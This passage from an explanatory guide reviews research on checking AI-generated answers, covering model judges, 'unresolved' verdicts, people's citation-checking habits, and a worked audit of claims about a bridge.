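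The best single model did about as well as Kohli's panel or better. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data, a panel of 21 judges was worth only about 2.6 votes but still beat every individual judge. A panel can therefore help, but much less than one would expect from its size.

Some questions don't need a model judge. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) compared seven model judges with a program that ran a fifth of the tests for each piece of code. The judges' majority vote was right 82.4% of the time and the test runs 87.6%, though the comparison favours the test runs because the full set of tests defined which code was correct. In one case, the judges rejected a correct solution by four votes to three, and one of them gave a mistaken derivation of its own. A citation can be checked in a similar way with a deterministic lookup, which applies a fixed rule and gets the same result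 each time, such as searching the archive page for "412".

| Check | Can catch | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Second run of the same model | A figure that came from an unlucky draw | Errors the model has learned, or that both runs copied from one page |
| Different model | A misread passage, or an error peculiar to the first model | Errors that both models learned from the same web pages |
| Deterministic lookup | Dead links, altered quotations, figures missing from the cited page | A false figure that the page does contain, or a true one used misleadingly |
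| Person | Missing context, or evidence that isn't online | Errors buried in long documents, and anything they don't take the time to check |

### Why a checker needs a third verdict

Suppose a checker compares 100 claims with accurate evidence and never misreads it. The evidence supports 60 claims, contradicts 10 and doesn't mention the other 30, of which 15 are true.

| Verdict when the evidence is silent | Wrong verdicts | Effect |
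|---|---|---|
| "False" | 15 | 15 of the 40 claims marked false are true |
| "True" | 15 | 15 of the 90 claims marked true are false |
| "Unresolved" | 0 | 30 claims still need evidence |

With only two verdicts, even a perfect reader gets 15 claims wrong. *LLMpedia* (2026) therefore instructs its fact-checker to answer "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement incompatible with the claim. Without this rule, according to the paper, a judge treats claims the evidence doesn't mention as refuted and labels too many claims false. The fact check by Onweller and colleagues has only two scores, so a claim gets 0 whether the source contradicts it, doesn't mention it or leaves it uncertain.

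Models don't reliably choose the "not enough evidence" verdict when they should. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites research on question answering in which large models tended to answer wrongly when the evidence was insufficient, and small models sometimes abstained even when it was sufficient.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, found that a fact-checking system abstained too often. They gave a small model 293 claims and made the relevant evidence easy to find. The system wrongly returned "not enough information" for 34 claims, and in 33 of those cases the model had received all the relevant evidence. The model itself abstained in 15 of the 33. In the other 18, it reached a definite verdict, but software rules meant to catch unsupported verdicts overturned it.

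One of these claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model correctly rejected the claim in its reasoning but entered "supported" as its verdict. The software found no passage to justify that verdict and changed it to "not enough information". On a set of real-world claims, the rules lowered accuracy by six percentage points, to 65.0%.

Letting a model abstain can also lose more correct answers than it prevents wrong ones. Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Verification*, had GPT-5.5 judge answers to medical questions using supplied evidence. Allowing it to answer "unknown" as well as true or false lowered its correct judgments from 95.6% to 92.9% and its wrong ones from 4.4% to 3.9%, so most of the judgments it withheld would probably have been right. But the model had little reason to abstain, because these were exam-style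 questions with evidence written to answer them, which doesn't exist for facts like the length of an obscure bridge.

An "unresolved" verdict is most useful as a signal to look for more evidence. In a separate test, Ranjan and colleagues had the model write out its medical reasoning and judge each option against it. Whenever the model answered "unknown", they looked up the option in a medical dictionary and had the model judge the question again. Accuracy rose from 92.0% to 96.2%.

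### How people check

Institutions often make a person responsible for the final check. According to *GauntletScore* (2026), the Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, proposed in September 2026 requiring a person to verify the citations and quotations in any filing prepared with generative AI.

People rarely check citations on their own. In an experiment with 303 people, reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), participants moved the mouse over a citation to see its address for 9.8% of the answers that had citations. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students clicked on only about 12% of them.

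People trust answers with citations more, even when the citations are irrelevant or invalid. Ding and colleagues gave some participants answers with links taken at random from other people's questions. Participants trusted these answers less than answers with relevant links, but more than answers with none. When they looked at the random links, they trusted the answers no more than answers without links. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Links increased trust in AI search results, and broken or invented links increased it as much as valid ones.

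When people do check, the kind of help they get matters. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (*To Believe or Not To Believe*, 2026) had 162 people judge facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30% of the facts were wrong. Each person saw the full article, the three most relevant paragraphs, or a model's explanation of the answer. The figures in the last column are approximate and derived from the study's averages.

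| What people saw | Time per correct judgement | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | About 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | About 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | About 41% |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but people who read the explanations missed far more errors. The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, so explanations that argued both sides might do less harm. For now, a tool that finds the passage and lets readers judge for themselves is more helpful.

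In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people used several tools to check an article full of statistics. They already had the right article, and on average they spent 24.3 minutes reaching six verdicts, or about four minutes each. At that pace, someone with ten minutes can check two or three claims. The participants marked 11.3% of the claims as unverifiable.

### Ten minutes with the bridge answer

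A user with ten minutes should begin with quick lookups and save most of the time for claims with weak sources:

1. **Minute 1:** Write out each claim so that it makes sense alone. If there are more than three, keep the ones that would do the most harm if wrong. The bridge answer has exactly three.
2. **Minutes 2 and 3:** Open the cited pages and search them for "1932", "412" and "first". The archive page has only the date. The article has the length and the "first" claim.
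3. **Minute 4:** Look up both pages in a web archive. A copy of the county's page from 2009 already includes the date. The article is from 2026 and names no source.
4. **Minutes 5 to 9:** Search for older evidence on the two claims that depend on the article, such as an engineer's report or a local history. Skip AI summaries, which may repeat the article. In this case, the user finds nothing.
5. **Minute 10:** Mark each claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved.

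An auditor with the provider's logs can go further:

1. Confirm that the stored record matches the answer, then read the retrieved pages as they were at the time.
2. Run the lookups on every page the search returned, including those the answer didn't cite. This turns up the page that gives 398 metres.
3. Search the provider's stored outputs for the wording of the 2026 article. The earlier answer turns up, with a date before the article's, so the article adds no evidence of its own.
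4. Have an accurate model from another developer judge whether the remaining pages support the claims, with all three verdicts available.
5. Have a person review the results. In a large audit, this should include a random sample of the verdicts on which the models agreed, because shared errors cause no disagreement. With three claims, the person can review them all.
6. Ask the county for records that are not online, such as the bridge's drawings.

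Before the county replies, the results are:

| Claim | User | Auditor | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1932 | Supported | Supported | A newspaper report from 1932, as a second source |
| It is 412 metres long | Unresolved | Unresolved, with another page giving 398 | A drawing or survey from before the model's first answer |
| It was the first steel arch bridge in its county | Unresolved | Unresolved | A list of the county's bridges from before that answer, with types and dates |

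The county archive supports the opening date, but the length and the claim that this was the county's first steel arch bridge still need a source that predates the model's answer. A new measurement would also settle the length. The "first" claim may be easier to disprove than to confirm, since a single older steel arch bridge in the county would contradict it. Until there is more evidence, the user can safely repeat only the opening date, and should credit it to the archive.
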